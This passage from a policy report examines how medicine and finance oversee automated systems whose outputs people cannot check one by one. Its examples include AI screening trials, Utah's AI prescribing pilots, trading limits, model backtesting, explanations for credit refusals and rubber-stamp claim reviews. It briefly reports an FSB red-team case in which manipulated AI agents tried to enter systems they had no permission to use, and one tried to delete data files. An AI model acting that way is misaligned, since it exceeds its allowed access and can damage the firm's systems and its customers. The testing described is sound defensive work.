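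A trial by Abràmoff and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2018, provided the evidence that replaced the doctor's check. They recruited 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. A specialist reading centre established who had more than mild retinopathy, using better images than IDx-DR had. After adjustment for how the researchers recruited some participants, the software's sensitivity (the share of people with the disease it caught) was 87.2%, and its specificity (the share of those without it that it cleared) was 90.7%. Before adjustment, it missed 25 of 198 people with the disease and wrongly referred 65 of 621 without it.

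Before the trial began, the researchers set goals of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity for IDx-DR. It therefore had to meet a more definite standard than human reviewers do, because human-review laws set no such minimums for them.

If the software refers a healthy patient, an eye specialist will soon discover the mistake. But if it misses the disease, it may be a year before anyone looks at that patient's eyes again. For patients the software doesn't refer, the trial takes the place of a human check, so its sensitivity figure matters more than its specificity.

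The manufacturer, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the system's diagnoses when clinics use it as directed, and carries malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association said in 2019 that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for misdiagnoses. This puts the cost on the party that can improve the software. A primary care doctor who can't recognise a wrong result can do little to prevent one, but is still responsible for making sure the patient gets the referral.

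### A cancer risk that nobody can see

Clairity Breast, which the FDA authorised in 2025, uses an ordinary screening mammogram to estimate a woman's risk of developing breast cancer within five years. A radiologist can check the same image for signs of an existing cancer, but cannot confirm a 4% risk of a future one. As with the loan default prediction described earlier, a single outcome cannot prove the score right or wrong.

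Researchers can check outputs that doctors cannot by comparing them with the outcomes of many patients. At the Radiological Society of North America's 2025 meeting, researchers reported that 5.9% of women whom the model classed as high-risk developed breast cancer within five years, compared with 1.3% of those it classed as average. The difference by breast density, which radiologists can see, was much smaller, at 3.2% for women with dense breasts and 2.7% for the others.

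The researchers didn't have to wait five years for these results because they could run the model on old mammograms and look up what had happened to the women since. This kind of test works for any prediction if someone has kept both the original data and the outcomes. It shows that the score identifies women at higher risk, but not that acting on the score saves lives. About 94 out of 100 women in the high-risk group will not develop cancer within five years, and some of them may have extra scans and biopsies they don't need.

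The score is advice to a clinician, who decides with the patient whether to arrange an MRI scan or more frequent screening. The clinician can therefore still be sued for malpractice for ignoring a high score or ordering needless tests. Courts have decided few such cases. A clinician's best defence would probably be that they followed professional guidelines for patients at that level of risk, since they can't defend the score itself.

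### Weak hearts in ordinary electrocardiograms

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. It does not directly show how much blood the heart pumps, which cardiologists normally measure with an ultrasound scan. In 2019, Attia and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic reported in *Nature Medicine* that a neural network could detect weak pumping from the ECG alone. They trained it on recordings from 44,959 patients and tested it on another 52,870. It correctly identified 86.3% of patients with weak pumping and 85.7% of those without it. The FDA cleared a version from the company Anumana in 2023.

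Doctors can't see in the ECG what the software has found, but they can check it with an ultrasound. If 2% of patients have a weak heart, these rates would produce about 17 correct alerts and 140 false ones per 1,000 patients. That is too many false alerts to justify starting treatment without a scan, but scanning 157 people to find 17 with a weak heart is reasonable. Doctors can therefore verify the alerts, but verifying the negative results would mean scanning everyone else too, leaving no reason to use the software.

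Some of the false alerts may have been early warnings. Attia and colleagues found that patients whom the network flagged despite a normal ultrasound were about four times as likely as those it had cleared to develop a weak heart later. A reviewer who overrode these alerts because of the scan would have been correct at the time, but might have discarded a useful warning.

A randomised trial then tested whether the alerts helped doctors in practice, which a test of the software's accuracy cannot show. Yao and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2021) followed 22,641 patients whose primary care teams either received the AI's results or did not. Doctors newly diagnosed a weak heart in 2.1% of patients with the AI and 1.6% without it, or about five more per 1,000.

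As with the breast cancer score, the clinician is responsible for deciding how to respond to an alert, and the manufacturer may be liable for a defective product. Device review can reduce the manufacturer's liability, because the U.S. Code bars states from imposing safety requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that this provision blocks many lawsuits over devices with full premarket approval. In 1996, it had allowed suits over a device cleared through the 510(k) route. The law is less settled for De Novo devices, such as IDx-DR and Clairity Breast. If a lawsuit against the manufacturer fails and the doctor behaved reasonably, an injured patient may have no one to claim compensation from.

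### Taking away the second reader

Sweden's MASAI trial tested whether AI could reduce human review in breast screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard procedure or to an AI-supported one, in which software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and the suspicious areas the software had marked.

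Radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI group than in the other group (61,248 compared with 109,692). They found 338 cancers with the AI and 262 without it, and false alarms affected 1.5% of women in the AI group and 1.4% in the other. Hernström and colleagues published these results in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025.

Some cancers that screening finds would never have caused harm, so finding more isn't necessarily better. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which are found between one screening and the next and include those that the first screening missed. In January 2026, *The Lancet* reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the result showed that the AI-supported procedure was not worse by more than the 20% margin the researchers had set. Sensitivity was higher with AI, at 80.5%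 compared with 73.8%, and specificity was the same.

MASAI is evidence that software can decide which patients need a second human opinion, but not that screening can do without people, because a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. The researchers measured the results of the whole procedure without checking whether the software had given each woman the right score. Those results include the effects of any mistakes radiologists made when they followed or overrode the AI, and the experiments on physicians suggest such mistakes could have undone the benefit. The trial used one AI product in one country, where radiologists have long experience of screening, so other programmes may get different results.

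### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is using staged trials to withdraw physicians from prescribing decisions that they are able to check. On 5 October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which AI prescribes acne treatments. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients upload photographs of their face and answer questions about their health. The AI prescribes only topical treatments for mild to moderate acne and refers other cases to a clinician. An earlier pilot, with the company Doctronic, lets AI renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs.

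Both pilots reduce physician review in three stages. The details for Nolla come from ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). The details for Doctronic come from Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* and, for the last stage, Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

| Stage | Nolla (new acne prescriptions) | Doctronic (renewals) |
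|---|---|---|
| Review before the prescription goes out | First 100 patients, with two physicians each approving every prescription | First 250 patients |
| Review of every case afterwards | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly | Next 1,000 patients |
| Review of a sample | 10% each month, plus every escalation or side effect | About 10% |

Dinsmore instead describes Doctronic's first stage as 250 renewals for each class of drug, which would require far more review than a total of 250 patients would.

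To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight. These conditions are clearer than anything in the human-review laws, but meeting them is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. If none of 100 patients suffers a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. If none of 500 does, it could be as high as about 0.6%. Nolla's chief medical advisor told KSL that the company had also tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand.

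Agreement between physicians and the AI is also an imperfect measure. Automation bias will raise it if the physicians see the AI's suggestion before they decide, and a system that prescribed better than the physicians would lower it. Neither problem is likely to be severe for mild acne, where the treatments are few and well understood.

Sampling in the last stage can detect a change in the overall error rate, but does little to protect individual patients. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten are wrong. A random 10% sample would contain none of the ten about a third of the time. Reviewing every reported side effect is therefore important, though it only finds mistakes that patients notice.

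The Doctronic pilot has met more resistance. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, said that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk, and that medicine also involves "judgment, context, and accountability" (Fortune, 2026). Drug Topics (2026) published the more specific objection that the AI, unlike a pharmacist, can't measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) calls the state's approach a "flawed regulatory playbook".

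In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend the pilot, but the state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argues that the pilot was operating safely because a physician still reviewed every renewal. That was a good answer for the first stage, but the pilot is meant to end that review, so for the later stages the state would have to rely on data from the first.

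The data were still thin about three months after the launch, when the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and rated disagreements between the AI and clinicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit deliberately, and the state did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot benefited patients. Unlike MASAI, the pilot has no control group, so even good results won't show how patients would have done with ordinary renewals.

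The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to exclude or limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. Patients whom the AI physically harms can still sue under any law that the agreement does not waive.

The agreement also leaves federal law in force. Under the FDA's guidance, software is a device if it recommends treatment directly to patients or analyses images for a medical purpose. Nolla's system appears to do both. Utah can suspend its own licensing rules, but it can't exempt a company from device law. The FDA could still decide not to enforce that law.

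### How European device law differs

The EU has no equivalent of the American exemption. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment normally needs certification by an outside body, even if a doctor can review its reasoning. The required scrutiny increases with the harm a wrong decision could do.

European law does not require a doctor to confirm every output either. In 2022, Oxipit's ChestLink received a European certificate to report on chest X-rays without a radiologist when it finds no abnormality. From August 2028, such systems will also be subject to the human oversight duties in Article 14 of the AI Act. Article 14 requires oversight only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a manufacturer could argue that it is enough to monitor the system's record and stop it when performance drops. A regulator that required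 a radiologist to review each normal scan would remove the product's main benefit.

### What made this possible

Medicine could replace the doctor's check partly because the patient's actual condition eventually becomes known. A reading centre can grade the retina, an ultrasound can measure the heart, and a cancer registry records who developed cancer. Many questions people ask a general-purpose model have no answer that can be checked this way. If a patient asks whether to have back surgery or live with the pain, the best choice depends partly on what they value, and even a good outcome won't show that the alternative would have been worse. Covering a wide range of questions is less of an obstacle when each has a definite answer. Microsoft could score MAI-DxO on many diseases because each case had a known diagnosis.

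Each system also had a narrow job, which helped. The FDA authorised IDx-DR only for adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and only with a particular camera. The trial needed 198 people with one disease. To test a general medical model on 1,000 diseases with the same number of patients for each, researchers would need nearly 200,000 confirmed cases. For a disease that affects one person in 10,000, they would have to screen about two million people to find 198. They could use old records instead, but those contain the mistakes of the doctors who wrote them.

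A general-purpose model may also avoid device review. Whether software is a device depends on what its maker intends it for, and a company can market a chatbot as a general assistant even though many people ask it about their symptoms. The U.S. Code also exempts administrative software for health care facilities, including tools that determine eligibility for health benefits. Insurers can generally use software to deny care without a device trial, although a denial can affect a patient as much as a diagnosis can.

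Frequent updates cause a further problem, because a trial tests one version of a system and a company may replace a general-purpose model several times before a trial like MASAI produces results. The FDA can approve a plan for future changes, so that a manufacturer doesn't have to apply again for each one. Such a plan suits a developer who retrains an eye-screening model on more photographs and repeats the same test, but it is harder to write for a model that acquires abilities its developer did not predict.

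Finally, someone has to be able to judge the evidence and refuse permission. The FDA can demand a company's data and reject a badly designed trial. Utah's AI office has less experience, though it consulted medical specialists and can cancel its pilots. No US agency has a comparable role for hiring software. Under the EU AI Act, providers of most listed high-risk systems, including hiring tools, will assess their own compliance.

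## What has finance done with outputs that people cannot check?

Financial regulators also let firms act on outputs that nobody checks individually. They require firms to limit what their trading systems can do, compare their risk models' forecasts with later losses, and give reasons when they refuse someone credit. Unlike the FDA, they rarely approve a particular piece of software before a firm uses it.

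### Limits on automated trading

An automated trading system can send hundreds of orders in the time a person takes to read one. Even with more time, a reviewer couldn't tell whether an order to buy 100 shares at $50 was a good one, because that depends on how the price moves next. The law therefore mainly limits the damage bad orders can do.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the Market Access Rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. It covers brokers and dealers that can send orders directly to a market or give customers such access. Their systems must block an order before it reaches the market if it would take the customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. According to the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), surveillance staff must also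 receive immediate reports of completed trades. With limited exceptions, the firm must have direct and exclusive control of these safeguards, so it can't rely on a customer's assurance that the customer's software is safe.

Suppose a broker blocks any order priced more than 5% away from the last trade. If a share last traded at $50, the system will stop an order to buy at $80. It will let through an order to buy at $51 even if the trade is foolish, because it checks only the price.

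The EU's equivalent is the regulation RTS 6, which has applied since January 2018. A template from AFM, the Dutch markets regulator, lists its requirements, including testing, controlled deployment, pre-trade controls, real-time monitoring and "kill functionality", which means a firm must be able to cancel some or all of its unexecuted orders immediately. The kill switch can't reverse completed trades, so the pre-trade limits on orders matter more.

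RTS 6 still requires people to respond to alerts, which monitoring systems must produce within five seconds of a problem. Orders normally go out without human approval, but if a pre-trade control blocks one that the firm still wants to send, a designated person can authorise it in exceptional circumstances, once the risk management function has verified it.

Article 9 of RTS 6, formally the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), also requires the firm to validate its trading systems and algorithms and write a report every year. According to a recital, this exercise should give the firm a "full understanding" of its algorithms and the risks they create, even if another company built them. Read strictly, this could exclude a trading model whose behaviour nobody can explain. But recitals don't create duties of their own, and a firm could argue that it understands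 a model well enough if it has tested how the model behaves under stress.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

On 1 August 2012, a software fault nearly destroyed Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares. A technician had installed new order-routing code on seven of Knight's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still contained a disused program. That morning's orders activated the old program, which kept sending orders to the market because it no longer detected when it had bought or sold enough.

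Knight sent more than four million erroneous orders in 45 minutes, according to Seward & Kissel's *SEC Fines Knight Capital $12 Million in First Ever Market Access Rule*. That is about 1,500 a second. The firm lost about $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

Knight's main risk-monitoring tool displayed the firm's positions on a screen, and senior staff saw them growing soon after the market opened. But the tool was not linked to order entry, as Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains, so orders did not stop automatically when Knight passed its capital limits. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a position limit of $2 million but ended up with about $3.5 billion in long positions and $3.15 billion in short positions. If those positions had built up at an even pace, an automatic stop at $2 million would have acted within about a second.

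Before trading began that morning, an internal system also sent staff 97 automated emails about the fault, but Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After trading began, the technology staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which set the old program running on those servers too. Finance Magnates' *A Costly Error* lists the SEC's findings, which include inadequate controls on how Knight tested and installed code and too little written guidance for staff on responding to a serious incident.

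The Market Access Rule was already in force, so the case shows that a rule about limits needs enforcement as much as a rule about reviewers does. Firms can also comply on paper by setting limits too high to have any effect. Mondaq's *SEC Settles Charges With Firm for Market Access Rule Violations* describes a later case in which Merrill Lynch disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014 because it had set its limits "so high that it rendered them ineffective". For one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, its limit was five million shares per order. This is similar to a reviewer rubber-stamping decisions, but an inspector can detect it by comparing the order limit with the stock's daily volume, while it is much harder to find out whether a reviewer read a file.

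### Counting the days a bank's model was wrong

Banks that trade shares, bonds and currencies use models to estimate how much they could lose in a day. A common estimate, the 99% value at risk, is the loss a bank expects to exceed on only 1% of days. As with a loan applicant's risk of default, a single result can't show whether the estimate was right.

International rules from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision require banks to test the model's record instead. The bank compares each day's estimate with the actual result over 250 trading days, about a year, and counts the exceptions, or days when it lost more than the estimate. With a correct model, each day has a 1% chance of an exception, so the average should be 250 × 0.01, or 2.5. Supervisors sort the results into three zones.

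If exceptions on different days are independent, the binomial distribution gives the chance that a model falls in each zone. The last column shows the chances for a model that understates risk, with losses exceeding its estimate on 2% of days.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Chance if the model is right | Chance if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | 10.8% | 53.1% |
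| 10 or more | Red | 0.025% | 3.0% |

If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would reject about one good model in nine. If they waited for ten, they would hardly ever reject a good model, but would miss nearly all those with twice the stated rate of exceptions. The yellow zone addresses this trade-off by increasing the penalty gradually. Under the original 1996 rules, a bank multiplied its average value at risk by at least three to calculate its required capital. The multiplier rose with each exception in the yellow zone and reached four in the red zone, where supervisors presumed that the model was faulty.

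The bank can therefore keep using a doubtful model for a while, but it has to hold more capital against the model's mistakes. Human-review laws have little like this. A review either counts as meaningful or doesn't, and a firm pays nothing extra as its reviewers get worse.

The count of exceptions leaves out the size of the losses. If the estimate is $10 million, a loss of $10.1 million and a loss of $400 million each count as one exception. Exceptions also cluster, because turbulent days tend to follow one another. A model can therefore stay in the green zone through several calm years and then fail repeatedly in a crisis.

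### American guidance on bank models

US regulators extended this way of thinking to all kinds of bank models. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued SR 11-7, guidance that asked banks to validate models by assessing whether their design made sense, monitoring them in use, and comparing their outputs with what later happened. The guidance also called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the expertise, independence and influence to get a model changed. These people resemble the reviewers in human-review laws, except that they review the model rather than each of its outputs.

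Three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation. The agencies accept that evaluating the theory behind some models may be impractical, and that comparing them with other models or using interpretability measures may be more practical. This accommodates machine-learning models that have no theory to evaluate. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they state that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it.

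A footnote says that generative AI and agentic AI are "not within the scope of this guidance" because they are new and changing quickly. This excludes, for example, a language model that drafts a bank's credit reports. The principles do apply to other AI models, such as a neural network that predicts loan defaults.

Under the footnote, a bank should still manage these systems, using suitable controls that it chooses through its own risk management and governance. Lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell read this as leaving generative and agentic AI subject to the general expectations for banks. Supervisors can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. The agencies plan to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

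American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers have to sort out many of the problems of agentic AI themselves. The systems whose work is hardest to check now have the least specific guidance. This makes less legal difference than it seems to, because the guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers. A bank that wants to let an AI agent approve payments has no federal validation standard to meet, or to cite in its defence if the agent goes wrong.

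The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that at meetings in late 2025, several banks said the older approach of validating a model by understanding how its inputs produce its outputs was not tenable for increasingly complex AI. They wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails around outcomes. The banks have an interest in an easier standard, but the Basel backtest already relies on outcomes, since the supervisor can count exceptions without knowing how the model produced its estimates.

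### Reasons for refusing credit

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses a consumer's application for credit must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The lender does not have to show that the applicant would have defaulted, and no person has to review the decision.

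A lender can give reasons fairly easily with a traditional scorecard, which adds up points for factors such as income and missed payments. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below other applicants, using either everyone who applied or only those whose total score was at or just above the pass mark.

In a complex model, the effect of one factor can depend on another, so there are no separate points to compare. Lenders can use a method called SHAP, which divides the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score among the inputs. It adds the inputs in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the result. Suppose a model gives these risks of default:

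- 5% for a reference applicant with low debt and a long time in their job
- 9% with high debt only
- 7% with a short time in the job only
- 20% with both

The refused applicant has both high debt and a short time in the job. Adding high debt first raises the risk by 4 percentage points, from 5% to 9%. Adding it second raises the risk by 13 points, from 7% to 20%, so the average is 8.5 points. The same calculation for the short time in the job gives 2 and 11 points, an average of 6.5. The two averages add up to the full 15-point difference, and high debt is the main reason for the refusal because its average is larger.

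If the lender instead uses a reference applicant who also has high debt, debt explains none of the difference between the two people, and the short time in the job explains all 11 points. The main reason for the refusal has changed, even though the model, the applicant and the refusal are the same. Both answers are arithmetically correct, so a lender can give an accurate reason when another would be equally accurate.

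Another problem, according to the consultancy Jaywing, is that a lender might explain a refusal with SHAP and later learn that the explanation was unstable because the method's assumptions did not hold. As in the Dun & Bradstreet case, even a stable explanation would let the applicant check the facts behind the refusal but not the prediction itself.

The duty to give reasons still somewhat limits what lenders can use. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, warned in a 2022 circular that lenders could not use a complex algorithm if it prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In a second circular in 2023, it added that a lender can't tick the closest item on the bureau's sample form if that isn't the real reason. These circulars explain how the bureau reads the law, but the duty itself comes from the Act and Regulation B. The circulars are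 also a poor guide to future enforcement, since the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents at once in May 2025.

Like Colorado's duty to explain, this limits opacity. In practice, cost may restrict lenders before the law does. A contributor to Eurofi's *Scaling AI in the EU financial sector* (2026) argues that in lending, proving that a complex model is fair and reliable and letting people challenge it may cost more than the lender gains from the model, unless the lender can automate those checks. In the EU, the SCHUFA ruling adds to that cost by bringing some credit scores under Article 22 of the GDPR.

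### The applicants whose outcomes nobody sees

A lender can backtest its scores for people who received loans, but not for people it refused. Suppose it accepts 8,000 of 10,000 applicants, predicts that 5% of those accepted will default, and finds after five years that 400 did, exactly as predicted. The model also predicted that 30% of the 2,000 refused applicants would default. If the true figure was 10%, then 1,800 of them would have repaid, 400 more than the model predicted, but the lender's records would not show this.

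It is harder for a lender to check a credit model than for a bank to check its estimates of trading losses. The bank sees a result every day whatever its model predicted, but the lender never learns whether the applicants its model rejected would have repaid. Those missing results matter most to people who want to contest a refusal.

Lenders can recover some of this information. They can look up whether refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders, although those who found another lender may not be typical. They can also use the repayment records of similar accepted applicants to estimate how refused applicants would have behaved, but this assumes that the model accounts for every important difference between the two groups.

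The best evidence would come from lending to a random sample of people below the cut-off. Of 200 people accepted from the 2,000, about 60 would default if the model was right and about 20 if the true rate was 10%, a difference that would be easy to detect. At a loss of $5,000 for each default, the test could cost $300,000. It may also harm the borrowers, since the lender expects them to struggle with the debt.

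### Regulators' doubts about human review

Some financial regulators now say that people can't review everything an AI system does. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, thought it more important for firms to retain overall accountability.

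In a speech on 30 June, *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that the Bank's rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that relying on a person to approve every agent's action was "unlikely to be realistic" (Breeden, 2026). Reuters described the speech as a potential change of approach, after the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough (Seers, 2026).

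Breeden's speech was mostly about the near future. Trading firms still use autonomous AI mainly for lower-risk work such as research, and shopping agents mostly recommend purchases that people then make. For agentic trading, Breeden raised the possibility of market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches, which would extend the Market Access Rule's approach from single firms to the whole market. If many agents react to the same event in the same way, they could together cause a crash even if each firm stays within its own limits.

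Kill switches have their own risks. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), some members of a group of industry and academic experts worried that switching off a system could also stop payments across the financial system. Cancelling a share order is usually harmless, but cancelling a payment may leave a company unable to pay its staff. A kill switch becomes less useful as a bank grows more dependent on the system it turns off.

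The Financial Stability Board (FSB) still supports human oversight. Its consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (June 2026), calls oversight meaningful if people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. Incentive is a useful addition to the usual definition, because a reviewer whose bonus depends on clearing cases quickly has a reason not to find mistakes. The draft suggests that people approve every decision where accuracy matters more than speed, such as decisions on health insurance claims. For other uses, it describes people intervening only when a system's confidence is low, or setting the limits within which an agent works. It also recommends investigating reviewers who always approve an agent's recommendations.

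The draft accepts that some monitoring may have to be continuous or done by AI, but it still holds the firm and its staff accountable. Being accountable for a mistake doesn't help them notice it. The argument for accountability is that a firm liable for errors has a reason to find better ways of catching them. That reason is weaker if the people who bear the loss, such as refused borrowers, never learn of the error.

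The FSB's final version of 15 October asks for more human oversight than the draft did. Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the final version calls for closer oversight of higher-risk uses and clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. A bank might let an agent pay invoices of up to £5,000 but require a person to approve larger payments and any payment to a new supplier. The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and warned that agents "do not reason like humans". A manager may be able to guess how a new employee will misunderstand an instruction, but has less basis for guessing how an agent will.

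DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes an FSB case study in which testers at a large life insurer manipulated AI agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. Tests like this can show where to place the triggers before an agent handles real money. But the FSB's practices are voluntary, so firms don't have to set any triggers.

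European banking officials put more weight on explanation. Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs' AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026) reports that the European Banking Authority wants human bankers always to be able to explain to customers and regulators how a bank is using AI. This need not conflict with Breeden's view, because a banker could explain what an agent is allowed to do and how the bank tests it without approving each action.

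### When backtesting works

The daily loss estimate is close to the ideal case for process validation. The bank learns the result the next day, records it whether the model was right or wrong, and gets 250 tests a year. Fraud detection on card payments is fairly close to the ideal, since customers usually report payments they didn't make, although some doubt remains about whether a blocked payment was fraudulent. Predictions about five-year loans are much harder to test, because by the time the results are in, the lender may have replaced the model and the economy may have changed.

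Backtesting is weakest where rare events cause most of the harm. Basel's rules for credit risk models are meant to give a bank enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 1,000. Suppose a bank has 20 years of records with no loss above the model's estimate. If the model is right, the chance of such a record is 0.999 to the power of 20, or 98%. If such losses come once in 100 years, ten times as often as the model implies, the chance is still 82%. Twenty good years barely distinguish a sound model from one that understates the risk tenfold. More loans don't solve the problem, because borrowers tend to default together in a recession, so even a million loans from a calm decade contain little information about losses in a severe recession.

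The FSB draft recommends benchmarking, or comparing a model's outputs with another model's, where there are too few real outcomes to test against. A large disagreement means that at least one model is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both may have been trained on data from the same calm years. The draft therefore advises choosing a second model that uses different data or methods, which may be difficult if most banks buy their AI from the same few companies.

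## How do firms weaken or avoid the review standard?

Firms can avoid the expense of proper review in several ways. Some keep a reviewer but give them almost no time. Others decide that the law doesn't cover their software, or lobby for a legal definition that excludes it. A firm may also let a reviewer take the blame for mistakes that person had little chance of catching.

### What 1.2 seconds a claim saves

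The best-documented case comes from American health insurance. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), ProPublica reported that Cigna doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx checked whether Cigna accepted the test or procedure on a claim for the patient's diagnosis. If not, a company doctor signed the denial, often in a batch and without opening the patient's file.

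That is about 100 hours of work. At ten minutes a claim, the doctors would have needed 50,000 hours, or roughly 150 people working full time for the two months. If a doctor costs $150 an hour, the shortcut saved about $7.5 million.

ProPublica also found some evidence of motive. Cigna staff calculated that adding one test of the nervous system to the list would produce about 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. A ten-minute review would have cost $25, so Cigna would still have saved money on that test as long as its doctors upheld about one denial in five. Proper review would have reduced the savings from PxDx, but probably not eliminated them.

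Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was simple sorting software, not AI, that it covered a limited set of low-cost tests and procedures, and that it kept nobody from getting treatment because doctors reviewed the claims after treatment. But a patient whose claim was denied could still have to pay the bill. A doctor or a clerk can check in seconds whether two codes match, but a mismatch doesn't show that a test was medically unnecessary, which is what the doctors were supposed to decide.

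Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* dismissed some of their claims and let others continue. When deciding whether to dismiss a claim, a court assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling did not settle whether the work of Cigna's doctors counts as a review.

A case against UnitedHealth concerns pressure on reviewers. Its subsidiary NaviHealth used an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need rehabilitation after leaving hospital. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep stays within 1% of the prediction. For a predicted stay of 20 days, that leaves a margin of less than five hours. Staff could assess patients but had little freedom to act on what they found. UnitedHealth said the tool was only a guide and did not make coverage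 decisions.

The patients' lawsuit, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, alleges that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The complaint also estimates that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, which are weak evidence about the other 99,800 cases because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota allowed the breach of contract claims to proceed and dismissed most of the others.

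### Laws that require a clinician to decide

California responded to such cases with SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025. An insurer may use software to help assess claims, but only a doctor or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. That person must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, as well as the treating clinician's recommendation. Colorado also passed HB 26-1139, a law on AI in health insurance decisions that takes effect in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026).

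SB 1120 is a mandate, so an insurer can't avoid it by accepting other duties. But many states already required doctors to assess medical necessity when Cigna was using PxDx, and Cigna's doctors did sign the denials. SB 1120 specifies in more detail what the clinician must consider, but it sets no minimum time for the review. It also doesn't cover many employers' health plans, because federal law largely prevents states from regulating plans that employers fund themselves.

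A regulator could enforce the duty with fairly simple records. ProPublica reported that one Cigna doctor denied about 121,000 claims in two months. Working full time on nothing else, the doctor would have had about ten seconds for each. An inspector needs no medical training to see that this is too little time to read a patient's history. A log showing an average review time of ten minutes would be much harder to interpret, because the doctor may have spent the time reading the file or answering email.

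### Adding a person to avoid the rules on automation

Cigna used doctors because the law required them. When a rule applies only to "solely" automated decisions, a firm has a different reason to add a person, because doing so may let it avoid the rule. Ben Wagner describes the result in *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019) as quasi-automation, in which people rubber-stamp an otherwise automatic process. His examples include border searches based on passenger data and the moderation of social media posts. Wagner suggests judging whether a person has any real influence by how much time, training, information and support they have, and whether they can change the result.

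Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, criticise the vocabulary that makes the review standard easier to weaken or avoid. They define "humanwashing" as using phrases like "human in the loop" to make a system look better without disclosing its weaknesses, by analogy with greenwashing. "Human in the loop" originally described machines that took in information from sensors and sent instructions back to the controls. A benefits decision has no such circuit, so saying that a caseworker is "in the loop" doesn't explain what the caseworker sees or when they can intervene.

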